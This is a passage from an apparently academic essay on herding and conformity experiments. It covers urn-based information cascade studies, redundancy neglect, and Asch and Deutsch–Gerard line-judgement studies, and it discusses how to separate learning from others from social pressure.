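The parameter λ measures how sensitive people are to the difference in expected payoff. At λ = 0 they guess at random, and as λ grows they come closer to always choosing the better option. The estimate from all sessions combined was 6.12. At that value, a person who thinks an urn has a probability of 2/3 names it about 88% of the time, while a person who thinks it has a probability of 54% names it only about 61% of the time.

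This helps us judge the 79 hard decisions in Anderson and Holt's data. If we take the earlier guesses at face value, the better urn had a posterior probability of about 54% in even the closest of those decisions. If subjects erred only because mistakes cost them little money, they should still have been right at least 61% of the time, but they were right 49% of the time. The low stakes explain part of the shortfall, but probably not all of it.

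Noise also means that every choice carries at least a little information, even the tenth A in a row, because someone with a conflicting ball is more likely to break a run than someone with a supporting one. Goeree and colleagues prove that beliefs in the model eventually converge on the truth. The standard theory predicts exactly one cascade per sequence, but the 40-person sequences with the less informative urns averaged 7.54 cascades. An extended version of the noisy model predicted 7.31.

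The extension was necessary because the basic model predicts random choices in tie trials, where 85% of subjects followed their own ball. Goeree and colleagues therefore let people count their own ball as α balls. If *p* is the probability of A given the earlier choices, someone who draws an *a* now believes

$$\pi=\frac{q^{\alpha}p}{q^{\alpha}p+(1-q)^{\alpha}(1-p)}$$

Here α is an information weight, estimated at 2.46, and α = 1 gives Bayes' rule. With two-to-one urns, a person with the estimated weight treats her own ball as shifting the odds by a factor of 5.5 instead of 2. In a tie between her ball and one earlier guess, she gives the urn matching her ball a probability of about 73%. With the λ estimated for this version (4.23), she should name that urn about 88% of the time, close to the 85% observed. Two earlier guesses against her would shift the odds by a factor of at most 4, so she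 would still lean towards her own ball.

Subjects might have behaved in the same way because they distrusted everyone else. Goeree and colleagues tested this with a model in which people believe that others choose more noisily than they really do. That improved the fit only slightly, and barely at all once the model included α. Letting people differ in how many steps ahead they reason improved the fit more. The model that combined these differences with α fitted best, but it lowered the estimated weight on one's own ball to 1.81. The estimated weight therefore depends on which other mistakes the model allows.

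The estimate also assumes that subjects have no social motives. A subject who enjoyed agreeing would choose the crowd's urn more often, and in a model with no term for this, her choices would look like a low weight on her own ball. The estimate was well above 1, which makes a strong taste for agreement unlikely in these sessions. An estimate below 1 could have meant either self-doubt or a wish to fit in.

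### How much evidence people need before they follow

*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 cascade experiments to find out when people abandon their own signal. For each combination of earlier choices and private signal, Weizsäcker used the data to estimate how often going against the signal would have been correct. The estimate did not assume that earlier players were rational, so it accounted for mistakes that made their choices less informative.

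When following others was the better choice, people failed to do so more than half the time. On average, they went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1. Someone with accurate expectations who wanted to earn as much as possible would do so once the odds passed 1 to 1.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues accept the approach but find a flaw in the estimates. Weizsäcker's method used the observed frequencies of urns and signals, although the experimenters knew the true probabilities and had told them to the subjects. Chance can distort those frequencies badly. Suppose a situation arises 12 times, with a private signal that is right two times in three. There is a chance of about one in 15 that the signal will be right five times or fewer. Contradicting the signal then looks like the better choice, and everyone who sensibly followed it appears to have made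 a mistake. In four of the experimental treatments, the raw frequencies implied that even the first player, who had seen nobody else's choice, should have gone against her own signal.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues applied the method to simulated players who were built to have correct expectations but choose noisily. In one simulation, these players made the better choice 88% of the time when it paid to follow others. Using the raw frequencies lowered that figure to 61%, so the test would have indicated a bias that didn't exist.

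Using the true probabilities and a slightly different collection of 13 experiments, they found the same bias, but smaller. Half of the subjects abandoned their signal once it had a 61% chance of being wrong (odds of about 1.6 to 1), compared with 68% in Weizsäcker's analysis. When following others paid more, 60% of choices were correct, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis. When sticking to one's own signal paid more, 92% were correct.

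The mistakes cost less than those percentages suggest. Subjects earned 87% of what they could have when they should have followed others, and 93% when they should have followed their own signal. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also cite a later experiment of their own with almost 20,000 decisions, in which the bias towards one's own signal nearly disappeared. Treating 2 to 1, or any other ratio, as a fixed feature of human judgement would be unwise.

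### Following too much without any pressure

The mistakes so far have mostly been decisions to go against the crowd, but isolated subjects can also follow it too much. In *Fragility of Information Cascades*, Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2008) put some subjects in a "low line" with signals that were right two times in three, and others in a "high line" with signals right four times in five. Everyone saw the low line's earlier guesses, and urn A had a prior probability of 55%.

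If two low-line subjects have said B and a high-line subject then draws an *a*, her ball shifts the odds by a factor of 4, which exactly cancels the two signals against it. She is back at the prior and should guess A. In theory, further B guesses should not change her answer. High-line subjects should have broken a cascade like this in 107 situations, but did so in slightly less than 35% of them.

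The subjects sat at isolated terminals, and high-line guesses did not appear in the history that others saw. In a second experiment, Koessler and colleagues also asked subjects for their beliefs and deducted from their pay an amount proportional to the square of the probability they gave to the wrong urn. Under this rule, a risk-neutral person earns most on average by reporting her true beliefs. The reported beliefs were consistent with the guesses and moved further towards the crowd's urn with each additional identical choice. Subjects who were only pretending to agree would have had no reason to report such beliefs.

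Some of this following may have been sensible, because low-line subjects did not always join a cascade when they should have. If those with a conflicting ball follow 70% of the time, another B choice has a probability of 0.9 when the urn is B and 0.8 when it is A, so it multiplies the odds on B by about 1.13. After two more B choices, the evidence against the high-line subject's *a* ball is just strong enough to make B the better guess. Koessler and colleagues likewise found that a model with errors in earlier decisions could account for what people did. However, almost everyone in the low line followed after more than four identical choices, so the later choices in a long run added very little evidence.

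A more serious mistake is redundancy neglect, which means treating choices that partly copy one another as independent evidence. It is hard to measure with two urns, because a subject who makes this mistake usually names the same urn as one who reasons correctly. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) replaced the urns with addition in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*. Each participant received a private whole number, saw every earlier participant's entry, and then estimated the sum of her own number and all the earlier participants' private numbers. Participants earned more for closer estimates.

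When participants moved one at a time, the correct method was to add their own number to the last entry, which should already include everything before it. About 75% did this. Most of the others overcounted, but participants still earned 76% of the maximum, compared with the 71% they would have earned by ignoring everyone else.

In the second treatment, four people moved at the same time in each period. Suppose the first four have the numbers 2, −1, 3 and 1, which add up to 5. The next four have 0, 1, −2 and 1. Each correctly adds 5 to their own number, so they enter 5, 6, 3 and 6. A person in the third period has −1. The four latest entries add up to 20, but they include the first group's total of 5 four times. She has to subtract it three times, which gives 20 − 15 − 1 = 4. If she adds her number to the latest entries without subtracting anything, she gets 19, and if she also adds the first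 group's entries, she gets 24.

Only about 35% of participants in the third period subtracted anything, and about 10% did in later periods, where the sums are less transparent. These errors compounded, giving early numbers too much weight in later entries. Eyster and colleagues estimated this weight, which should be exactly 1. Nine of the ten estimates were above 1, ranging from 3.0 to 19.6. On average, participants would have earned substantially more by entering their own number and ignoring everyone else.

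A wish to fit in is a poor explanation for this much excess influence. In the worked example, the latest entries lie between 3 and 6. Someone who wanted to agree with the others would enter a number in that range, which would also be close to the right answer. The person who enters 19 is far from all of those entries because she has counted the same evidence several times.

Redundancy neglect doesn't appear in every experiment. In *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2021) had subjects state in sequence what they believed a good was worth, after seeing earlier statements and a private signal. The results fitted overconfidence in one's own signal, not redundancy neglect. This conflicts less with Eyster and colleagues' findings than it seems to, because most of their participants who moved one at a time also avoided overcounting. Overcounting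 became severe when several people drew on the same earlier entries at once, as customers do when they read existing reviews before writing their own.

Outside the laboratory, a person who has heard the same view from four colleagues may not know that all four got it from one report. If she gives up a well-founded opinion of her own, she has deferred to them more than the evidence warrants, but she may sincerely believe the view. A researcher who subtracted the Bayesian prediction from her behaviour and called the remainder "conformity pressure" would be measuring her mistake in counting one report as four independent sources. To detect pressure, the researcher has to compare people who have the same evidence, with the same overlaps in it, but different social reasons to agree.

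## Changing what the crowd knows and what agreement pays

An experimenter doesn't need to estimate such mistakes if the crowd's choices contain no information. Those choices don't change the odds, however many times a person counts them, so anyone who copies them knowing this must have some reason other than evidence.

This uninformed-crowd control needs two comparisons. Suppose subjects give the crowd's answer in 70% of critical trials when the crowd is informed, 25% when it is uninformed, and 10% when they answer alone. The 45-point difference between the informed and uninformed crowds reflects informational influence, and the 15-point difference between the uninformed crowd and the solo baseline needs another explanation. This split is only rough, because a subject who has both informational and other reasons to follow will follow both crowds, and so adds nothing to the 45 points even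 though the evidence alone would have persuaded her.

The other approach is to pay people for agreeing. This gives them a motive to conform, and the experimenter can see how it affects the data.

### Choosing to watch people who know nothing

In *Conformity in the lab*, Goeree and Yariv (2015) built a guessing game in which nobody could learn anything by watching the others. A coin toss selected a jar with seven red balls and three blue ones, or a jar with the colours reversed. The first three subjects guessed without seeing a ball. From the fourth place on, each subject chose between privately drawing one ball and looking at the "history of play", which listed only guesses by people who had not seen a ball.

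A correct guess earned a dollar and a wrong one 10 cents. A subject who draws a ball and names the jar it points to is right 70% of the time and earns 73 cents on average. One who chooses to see the history of others' guesses instead earns 55 cents on average, however she uses it. That choice costs her 18 cents, about a quarter of the 73 cents. Copying the others then costs nothing more, because she has no better way to guess.

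Subjects chose to see the history of guesses 34% of the time, and in 88% of those cases they followed it. Goeree and Yariv had told them that nobody would learn which kind of information they had chosen, so they had little approval to gain. At face value, the result shows a taste for following others, which people might have even without social pressure. To find out whether pressure adds to this taste, a researcher would have to use the uninformed crowd and also vary who can see the answers.

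Perhaps subjects were saving effort, since 18 cents may not be worth much thought. Goeree and Yariv checked this by raising the stakes five-fold, which made the history cost 90 cents. Subjects who were saving effort should then have chosen the history less often, but nearly 50% of choices were for it. However, random choice between two buttons would also produce about 50%. The 88% rate of matching the history is harder to explain this way, since random guesses would have matched it only about half the time.

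Goeree and Yariv also ran a version in which everyone's pay depended on whether the majority guessed right. Some subjects might have copied because they disliked earning more or less than the others, and this version removed that motive because everyone earned the same. Subjects chose to see the history even more often, in 51% of cases, but only 59% of those who saw it then followed the majority.

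Only looking increased under majority pay, from 34% to 51% of cases, although Goeree and Yariv describe these results as amplified. Subjects who looked followed less often, 59% of the time rather than 88%, so the share of cases in which subjects both looked and followed was 30% under either pay scheme. Looking had also become much cheaper, because in a sequence of 15 people one vote matters only if the other 14 split evenly. If they guess at random, that happens about one time in five, and the expected cost of ignoring the ball is less than 4 cents.

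The majority version was also meant to rule out strategic voting, in which a voter who thinks that others are uninformed looks at the history and votes against it to cancel them out. Given the 59%, this wasn't the main pattern, but a mixture of followers and opposers could have produced that figure.

### Did subjects know that the history was worthless?

The control fails if subjects think the crowd's choices are informative. Crosetto and Filippin (2016) point out that people may imitate behaviour with no bearing on their own payoff because they believe it contains information. Goeree and Yariv's design gives some protection against this, because subjects must give up a fairly informative private ball to see the history. Even a subject who thought that a complete list of earlier guesses would always reveal the right jar would need to be at least 40% sure that she was getting such a list before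 choosing it over the ball.

Goeree and Yariv asked subjects to explain their behaviour in their own words, and a research assistant classified the answers from the low-stakes sessions. According to the online appendix to *Conformity in the Lab* (2014), 28% of subjects under individual pay were confused about some part of the design, including the 17% who thought that the history showed the guesses of everyone before them. Subjects who believed this could sensibly choose the history to get information.

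Subjects who showed no sign of confusion chose the history 17% of the time, half the overall rate of 34%. If the 34% comes from the same sessions, the confused subjects must have chosen it nearly 80% of the time. In the last four of the ten periods, the rate among the unconfused subjects was down to 12%, which is close to the error rate in other urn games. Across 14 cascade experiments, about 10% of first movers named the urn that their own ball made less likely, even though they had nobody to copy.

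Goeree and Yariv think they overcounted the confused participants, because people may make up a muddled justification afterwards for something they simply felt like doing. They also found that, even among the unconfused, the share choosing the history rose by about 1.6 percentage points with each place in the sequence, as the history grew longer. Random mistakes would not produce that trend, but it could come from either a wish to join a larger group or a lingering belief that so many people must know something.

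The explanations also reveal a limit of raising the stakes. Someone who misunderstands the rules will choose the history however high the stakes are, so raising them can expose laziness but not confusion. An experimenter needs both checks, and testing subjects on what the crowd knows before they start is better than classifying their explanations afterwards. Another check on laziness is to offer a suggestion from a random device. If subjects copy the device as often as they copy uninformed people, their copying does not depend on the suggestion coming from a person.

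### Do people overrate what others know?

In Goeree and Yariv's game, drawing a ball was always the better choice, so every mistake looked like conformity. Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues (2019) raised this objection in *Information choice in a social learning experiment* and designed a game in which the better choice could depend on a subject's place in the sequence. Their 128 subjects played in groups of four and in pairs, with urns whose balls were split two to one. The first subject drew a ball. Each later subject chose between drawing a ball and seeing all the earlier guesses, which in this game could contain information.

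If nobody makes mistakes, the second subject gains nothing by looking, because the first guess is right two times in three, just like a ball. The third subject gains nothing either. The first two guesses are both right 4/9 of the time and split 4/9 of the time, and a split leaves her tossing a coin:

$$\frac49+\frac12\cdot\frac49=\frac23$$

The fourth subject does gain from looking at the earlier guesses, because the majority of three independent guesses is right 20/27 of the time, or 74%. Since people sometimes guess against their own ball, the second and third subjects should draw a ball, and only the fourth should look.

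In the groups of four, 17% of those in second place looked, compared with 59% in third and 84% in fourth. Duffy and colleagues conclude that most people have a bias towards social information, the reverse of the bias towards one's own signal in the standard game. They suspect the earlier finding is partly a product of the design. In a standard cascade experiment, following others is usually the better choice, so most mistakes consist of ignoring them.

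The evidence for the new bias comes mainly from the third place. A subject there who looks at the two earlier guesses, and sides with the first guesser if they differ, always gives the first guesser's answer. First guessers were right 63.9% of the time, so looking lowers her chance of being right by 2.7 percentage points compared with a ball. With a £5 prize and a one in twelve chance that the round would count, that reduces her expected winnings by about a penny. In fourth place the loss was too small for anyone to be expected to notice. Looking would have led to the right answer 66.2% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a ball, because earlier subjects had made mistakes or had themselves looked.

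Few subjects looked from second place, which suggests that a taste for following was not the main cause. Looking from there also leaves a subject with the first guesser's answer, so it costs her the same penny. Duffy and colleagues attribute the jump in looking between the second and third places to tie neglect: subjects think of two guesses as better than one ball and forget that the guesses may disagree. A wish to join two people and not one would also fit the jump, but a subject can't join two people who disagree, and the guesses were split in 37% of the cases where a third subject looked.

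Duffy and colleagues also addressed curiosity, which could have led some of Goeree and Yariv's subjects to choose the history. They showed everyone both the ball and the earlier guesses at the end of each round, so nobody had to give up seeing the ball to find out what the others had guessed.

In pairs, 28% of subjects looked when they were second, compared with 17% in groups of four. The second subject has the same information in both cases, but in a group of four, two more people follow. Some subjects may have drawn a ball to help those later people, as March and Ziegelmeyer's observed subjects seem to have done. Being in a group of four may also have made people think harder.

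In both experiments, many people watched others when seeing a ball would have served them better, but the results suggest different reasons. Tie neglect can't explain why anyone would give up a quarter of their expected earnings to see guesses they know carry no information. However, the unconfused subjects in Goeree and Yariv's low-stakes sessions seldom did so. People who overrate what others know could account for most of the excess watching in both experiments, which would leave a fairly small share to be explained by a taste for following.

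Opposite individual biases can also cancel out in an average. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Lone wolf or herd animal?*, separated rational learning from a bias for one source by varying how often the right answer changed between periods. Other people's guesses from the previous period were the better guide when the answer seldom changed, and a fresh private signal was better when it changed often. According to their abstract for the Tinbergen Institute's *Micro Seminars EUR*, behaviour looked unbiased overall only because "lone wolves" and "herd animals" were about equally common. Some people may therefore have a taste for following even when the average rate of following is close to the Bayesian one.

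### Three ways of paying for the same guesses

Hung and Plott changed how subjects were paid but not what the crowd knew. Their first payment rule was Anderson and Holt's, which rewards each subject for her own correct answer. Under the second, everyone's pay depended on whether the majority was right. Under the third, a subject earned more for matching the majority than for being right.

The table shows a subject's best guess under each rule when earlier guesses conflict with her own ball, assuming she expects the others to play the same way.

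| Her situation | Paid for being right | Paid if the majority is right | Paid mainly for agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, after one guess against her ball | Either | Her own ball's | The earlier subject's |
| Third, after two guesses against her ball | The others' | Her own ball's | The others' |

The first subject should guess the urn her own ball suggests under all three rules. Majority pay changes the later guesses because a person who copies adds nothing to the group's information. *Information Cascades Revisited* (2012) considers an extreme case in which everyone's pay depends only on the last person's guess. Everyone else should then ignore the earlier guesses and report their own evidence, so that the last person can combine the evidence. With ten people and urns that hold a two-to-one mix of balls, the majority is right about 86% of the time if everyone follows their own ball,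 and about 80% of the time if they form cascades and follow their own ball only in a tie.

Cascades became much rarer under majority pay. This is good evidence that subjects paid for their own accuracy had been following others to earn more. The signals, public history and observers were the same under both pay rules, so if subjects simply liked to agree, cascades should have been about as common under both. Goeree and Yariv's majority version is broadly consistent with this. Although more of their subjects looked at the history under majority pay, those who looked were much less likely to follow it.

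Hung and Plott also observed substantial cascades when they rewarded agreement. That alone isn't a useful sign of conformity, because cascades were common under individual pay too. *Herding with and without payoff externalities* (Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider, 2007) compares earlier experiments and reports that Hung and Plott's subjects under individual pay went against their own signal in 77% of the cases where following a cascade required it. That leaves little room for a reward for agreement to raise the rate.

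The second subject's guess is more revealing. Let *c* be the pay for a correct guess and *r* the pay for matching the final majority. Let *p* be the probability that the crowd's answer is right, and *m* the probability that the majority ends up choosing it. If we ignore her own small effect on the majority, she should follow when

$$c(2p-1)+r(2m-1)>0$$

In a tie, *p* is one half and the first term disappears. She should then follow the crowd whenever she thinks the majority is more likely than not to end up on the crowd's side. Anderson and Holt's subjects, who earned nothing for agreeing, followed the crowd in only 16% of ties. A reward for agreement should raise that figure sharply and make cascades begin with the second person instead of the third.

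A large enough reward for agreement also makes people follow a crowd that knows nothing. Suppose agreeing with the majority pays twice as much as being right, and the ball a participant draws implies a one in three chance that the crowd's answer is right. She should follow the crowd if she thinks there is more than a 58% chance that the majority will choose that answer.

A payment for matching the majority stands in for social approval, but real social evaluation can also encourage people to differ from the majority. *Incentives for Conformity and Anticonformity* (Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz, 2020) shows in a theoretical model that possible punishment by others gives people a reason to conform, while possible reward gives them a reason to stand out. An experiment that pays only for agreement reproduces only the incentive to conform.

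### Rewards for matching earlier or later people

Drehmann and colleagues varied whose agreement affected a subject's payoff. They ran the experiment on a German website in spring 2002, and more than 2,400 of the project's more than 6,000 subjects took part in these treatments. Subjects in groups of 20 chose one after another between investments A and B. A had a 55% chance of being the successful one, and each subject received a private tip that was right 60% of the time. A correct choice earned 10 "Lotto-Euros", tickets in a lottery for prizes of 1,000 euros.

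The treatments added or subtracted a small amount for each of the other people who made the same choice. In the table, a run is an unbroken series of identical choices, so fewer runs mean more stable agreement. The last column gives the correlation between which investment was ahead after two people had chosen and which was ahead at the end.

| Treatment | Effect of each matching choice on pay | Runs per group | Correlation |
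|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 9.8 | 0.08 |
| Network, small reward | +0.4 for anyone in the group | 8.6 | 0.28 |
| Network, large reward | +1 for anyone in the group | 4.5 | 0.86 |
| Follower | +0.4 for later people | 9.6 | 0.21 |
| Early bird | −0.4 for earlier people | 10.4 | 0.20 |
| Hipster, small amounts | −0.4 for earlier people, +0.4 for later | 11.9 | −0.30 |
| Hipster, large amounts | −1 for earlier people, +1 for later | 12.3 | −1.0 |

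The large network reward had by far the strongest effect. With 19 other people in the group, agreement could earn up to 19 Lotto-Euros, almost twice the 10 for being right, whereas the small reward could earn at most 7.6. The large reward could matter as early as the second choice. Suppose the first person picks B and the second has a tip for A. If the first followed his own tip, the two tips cancel and A is again 55% likely to be right, so A is worth 5.5 Lotto-Euros and B 4.5. Matching the first person's choice adds 1 to B, which makes the two equal. If the second person also expects most of the others to pick B, B is worth more.

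The 0.86 is imprecise because only six groups played with the large reward, but the pattern across treatments is as expected. No network group ended in an even split, compared with 9% of baseline groups and 61% of hipster groups.

Subjects seem to have paid more attention to people who had already chosen than to people who had yet to choose. Final splits did not differ significantly between the follower treatment and the baseline, or between the hipster and early bird treatments. The treatments in each pair differ only in the reward for matching later people. Expected followers may still have had some effect, since the correlation with the final majority after five people was 0.71 in the follower treatment and 0.23 in the baseline.

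Drehmann and colleagues also ran treatments that changed what subjects knew about the crowd. In the baseline, subjects went against their own tip in only 34% of the cases where a cascade called for it, possibly because they didn't trust strangers on the internet to choose sensibly. When another treatment showed them everyone's tips as well as their choices, they no longer had to rely on others choosing sensibly, and the rate rose to 41%. In a separate sample of McKinsey consultants, it rose from 16% to 52%. Distrust therefore explains part of the reluctance to follow, and apparently much more of it among the consultants.

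In another experiment, subjects could see how much their predecessors had earned in unrelated rounds, and they tended to copy the most successful one. The most successful predecessors chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 56% for subjects in general, so copying them was a somewhat sensible way to get information, even though in theory those earnings should not have mattered.

The first players' choices also show why a solo baseline is indispensable. Of the first players whose tip was for B, 46% chose A, although B was the better choice and they had nobody to follow. Drehmann and colleagues think that people stuck too closely to the initial 55%. If a later player with a tip for B chose A after a run of As, an experimenter without the first players' data would probably attribute that choice to the crowd's influence.

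### When agreement becomes a coordination game

Paying people to agree creates a new problem, because each person's best choice now depends on what she expects the others to do. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and it can have several stable outcomes. In the network treatment with the small reward, everyone could follow the first person, everyone could choose A whatever their tips, or everyone after the first person could do the opposite of what he did. Once people expect one of these patterns, each does best by following it. They can therefore be unanimous without having learned anything from one another and without caring about approval.

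Drehmann and colleagues compared the 18 network groups with these patterns, allowing up to four of the 20 people in each group to deviate. Eleven groups fitted at least one pattern. Three of them had clearly followed the first person. Another seven could equally well have followed the first person or all chosen A, and one could have either opposed the first person or all chosen A. Even though the experimenters had created the motive, they often couldn't tell which rule had produced the agreement.

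Starting with even odds would make A a less obvious choice to settle on. With uneven odds, the informative groups are those whose first person chose B, because following him and always choosing A then lead to opposite results. An experimenter can also ask subjects to predict the final majority before they choose. Someone who likes to agree with the people she can see should follow them even if she expects later subjects to choose differently, while someone who is coordinating should follow her prediction.

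The most direct check is to pay subjects only for matching people who have already chosen. Those choices are fixed, so subjects don't have to forecast them, and any extra following must be a response to the reward. Drehmann and colleagues rewarded agreement with the whole group or with later people, but never with earlier people alone.

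## Comparing public with private answers

An experimenter can also study the wish for approval without paying anyone to agree. In an audience manipulation, the experimenter gives everyone the same evidence and changes only who can see their answers. If people stop following the crowd once their answers are private, conformity pressure is the likely reason they followed it in public. Psychologists have used this method since the 1950s, mostly by asking participants to compare the lengths of lines.

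### Asch's line task

Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, seated one male student in a classroom with about eight others. The experimenter displayed a card with one vertical line and a card with three, and each person in turn called out which of the three matched the first. The other students were scripted peers, whose answers Asch had fixed in advance. On 12 of the 18 rounds, they all named the same wrong line, which was 0.75 to 1.75 inches too long or too short. The real subject spoke second to last. Asch told the scripted peers not to argue with the subject, look directly at him or act surprised.

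The 123 subjects gave wrong answers on 36.8% of these critical trials, or 4.41 out of 12 on average. About a quarter of them gave no wrong answers, and a similar number gave at least eight. As a baseline, 37 other students wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's, and they made three mistakes in 444 judgments (0.7%). The subjects in the main experiment could evidently see just as well, because they made only three mistakes in 738 judgments when the scripted peers answered correctly.

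### Why an easy task does not rule out inference

An easy task seems to weaken the case that subjects follow others because they learn from their answers. In an urn experiment, a subject's only private evidence is a ball whose color indicates the correct urn two times in three, so she can learn a lot from other people's guesses. A student who can plainly see which line matches has little to learn from anyone, so if he names a different line, he presumably has another reason.

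However, an easy task also makes other people's answers better evidence. If the student's eyesight is right 99.3% of the time, what he sees should shift the odds by a factor of about 150. If the others see equally well and report honestly, each of their answers should shift the odds by the same factor. One opposing answer then cancels what he sees, and a second puts the odds at about 150 to 1 against him. With eight opponents, a student who followed Bayes' rule would go along with the crowd every time. Deutsch and Gerard similarly wrote that a person with his eyes closed might safely stake his life on such a group being right.

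A student who resists must therefore doubt that the others are honest and independent witnesses, and many of Asch's subjects did. Some suspected that everyone was copying the first person to answer. In that case the eight answers provide no more evidence than one, and the student is in the same position as an urn subject in a tie trial. Others wondered whether they had misunderstood the instructions, or whether the lines created an optical illusion. All of these explanations are strange, but so is the idea that eight people with normal eyesight can't see an obvious difference. The line task still involves inference, but unlike the urn game it has no Bayesian benchmark, because what the student should believe depends on how likely he thinks each explanation is.

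Varying the size of the majority does little to separate the two effects, because more opponents provide more evidence and also make disagreement more embarrassing. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports errors on 3.6% of critical trials with one opponent, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three, after which larger groups made little difference. Giving the subject a partner who answered correctly cut his errors to about a quarter of their usual level. This result is just as ambiguous, because the partner both provided evidence for the correct answer and spared the subject from disagreeing alone.

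One of Asch's collaborators, Dorothy Dinnerstein, had the better idea of asking subjects how the lines look to them instead of which line is equal. Asch thought this would measure people's willingness to report an experience that differed from everyone else's. Other people's answers may be good evidence about the length of a line, but they are poor evidence about how it looks to you. A subject who understood the question and still gave the group's answer would probably be misreporting.

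### What the subjects said about their answers

Asch interviewed each subject right after the experiment and found three kinds of yielding. A very few subjects seemed unaware that they had given any wrong answers. Others saw the lines correctly but decided that their eyes must be at fault. A third group knew what they saw but didn't want to be different. "It is hard to be in the minority", one of them said. Only this last group should answer differently in private, because the others believed what they said.

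Some participants who rarely or never yielded had also come to believe that the majority was right. They kept giving their own answers because they thought the experimenter had asked them to report what they saw. The majority had changed their beliefs but not their answers, so the number of wrong answers can understate informational influence as well as overstate it.

The interviews are less reliable on how often people yielded. Asch asked 58 subjects how many times they had gone against their own first choice, and on average they underestimated by 4.0. Several who had followed the majority ten times or more reported doing so only once or twice. He asked another 49 subjects how often they had *disagreed* with the group, and they underestimated by only 0.92. Poor memory would presumably have affected both answers about equally, so Asch concluded that most of the subjects who had yielded were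 unwilling to admit it. If people misreport how often they conformed, their explanations of why they conformed may also be unreliable.

### Letting the subject write his answer

In another of Asch's experiments, the real subject arrived "late". The experimenter gave an excuse for leaving him out of the spoken answers and asked him to write his answers down instead. He sat in the usual seat, heard the same wrong answers and waited for his turn before writing.

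The 14 subjects in this version made an average of 1.50 errors each, an error rate of 12.5%. When the scripted peers chose the worst of the three lines, the writers made ten errors, each time picking the line in between rather than the majority's choice. Among the subjects who spoke aloud, 81% of the errors on such trials matched the majority.

The drop from 36.8% to 12.5% removes about two thirds of the errors that the crowd caused above the solo baseline. If the written answers were truly private, conformity pressure would account for roughly that share, and informational influence for the remaining third.

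The written answers were not fully private, however, because all but one of the writers assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's. They said this hadn't affected them, but Asch gave that little weight because his subjects generally underestimated how much their circumstances had influenced them. Pressure may therefore explain some of the remaining third too. But a latecomer who doesn't take part in the spoken round may feel less like a member of the group, so the drop could reflect more than the change from speaking to writing. The sample of 14 people is also small, given how much Asch's subjects differed from one another.

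### Partitions, rewards and written records

Deutsch and Gerard ran a larger set of comparisons with 101 students at New York University. Each student judged two series of 18 sets of lines. In the visual series the lines stayed in view, and in the memory series the experimenter removed them before anyone answered. Each series had 12 critical trials, for a total of 24.

In the face-to-face condition, as in Asch's experiment, each student answered aloud alongside three scripted peers, some of whom answered first. In the anonymous conditions, four real students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. The experimenters told each student that they were Subject 3 and that the bulbs on their panel showed the other three students' answers, but an accomplice controlled the bulbs and showed everyone the same wrong answers.

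The table shows the average number of errors in the direction of the crowd.

| Condition | Students | Lines in view (of 12) | From memory (of 12) | Total (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 13 | 3.00 | 4.08 | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 13 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, group reward | 15 | 5.60 | 6.87 | 12.47 |
| Anonymous, own answer first on an erasable pad | 11 | 1.63 | 2.27 | 3.90 |
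| Anonymous, own answer first on an unsigned sheet | 11 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1.37 |
| Anonymous, own answer first on a signed sheet | 13 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.38 |
| Face to face, own answer first on an unsigned sheet | 12 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 1.67 |
| Face to face, own answer first on a signed sheet | 13 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 2.52 |

Deutsch and Gerard had no solo group, so they relied on Asch's, whose members averaged well under one error each. That comparison is fair only for the visual series, because Asch's solo students made fewer judgments and always had the lines in front of them. With the lines in view, the anonymous students averaged 2.77 errors in 12 trials, compared with 0.08 for the 37 students in Asch's 1956 control group, a difference that poor eyesight can't explain.

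### How much did anonymity remove?

Anonymity reduced the total from 7.08 errors to 5.92, or by about a sixth. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that the audience mattered, and that people who still made errors under anonymity were treating the others' answers as evidence. If they were right, informational influence caused far more of the errors than conformity pressure did. In the visual series, the partitions and buttons removed only about 8% of the errors that the group had caused, whereas having people write their answers removed about two thirds of them in Asch's experiment.

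I would not read that contrast as a disagreement about human nature.

In Asch's experiment, the participants who wrote their answers gave them only to the experimenter, so the scripted peers never learned them. Deutsch and Gerard's students thought that each button they pressed lit a bulb on everyone else's panel, so they believed their answers were public, although their names were supposed to be hidden.

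The experimenters had assumed that students in the anonymous condition would realise nobody could tell which of them was Subject 3, but questionnaires afterwards showed that many had not. For these students, the partition only hid the others' facial reactions. Deutsch and Gerard thought that clearer instructions would have produced a larger effect, which is plausible. Some of the 5.92 errors left under anonymity were also made by students who still felt exposed, so not all of them can count as informational influence.

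The partitions may also have changed the evidence available to students. Students in the face-to-face condition heard people answer without hesitation, while anonymous students saw only bulbs indicating the others' answers. A confident voice gives a student reason to believe the speaker as well as to feel awkward about contradicting them. A cleaner test would show everyone the same bulbs and vary only whether the others can see their answers.

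The size of the effect is also very uncertain. If these students varied as much as Asch's, two groups of 13 would differ by 1.16 errors or more at least four times in ten, even if anonymity had no effect. Deutsch and Gerard report a *p* value of 0.001 for the difference, which would require their students to have varied much less than Asch's. "About a sixth" is therefore a poor estimate of the effect for anyone other than these 26 students.

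### Why the group reward is hard to interpret

The group reward more than doubled the errors, from 5.92 to 12.47. The experimenters told the students offered it that their group was one of 20, and that every member of the five most accurate groups would win a pair of tickets to a Broadway play. Each member's wrong answers counted against the group.

This reward was for accuracy, whereas Hung and Plott paid for agreement. A student who trusted her own eyes could only hurt the group by copying a wrong answer, yet the students now copied on more than half of the critical trials. Seven of the 15 said without being prompted that they felt obliged to the others, and nobody in the ordinary anonymous condition did. Deutsch and Gerard took this as strong evidence of normative influence among people who feel they belong to a group.

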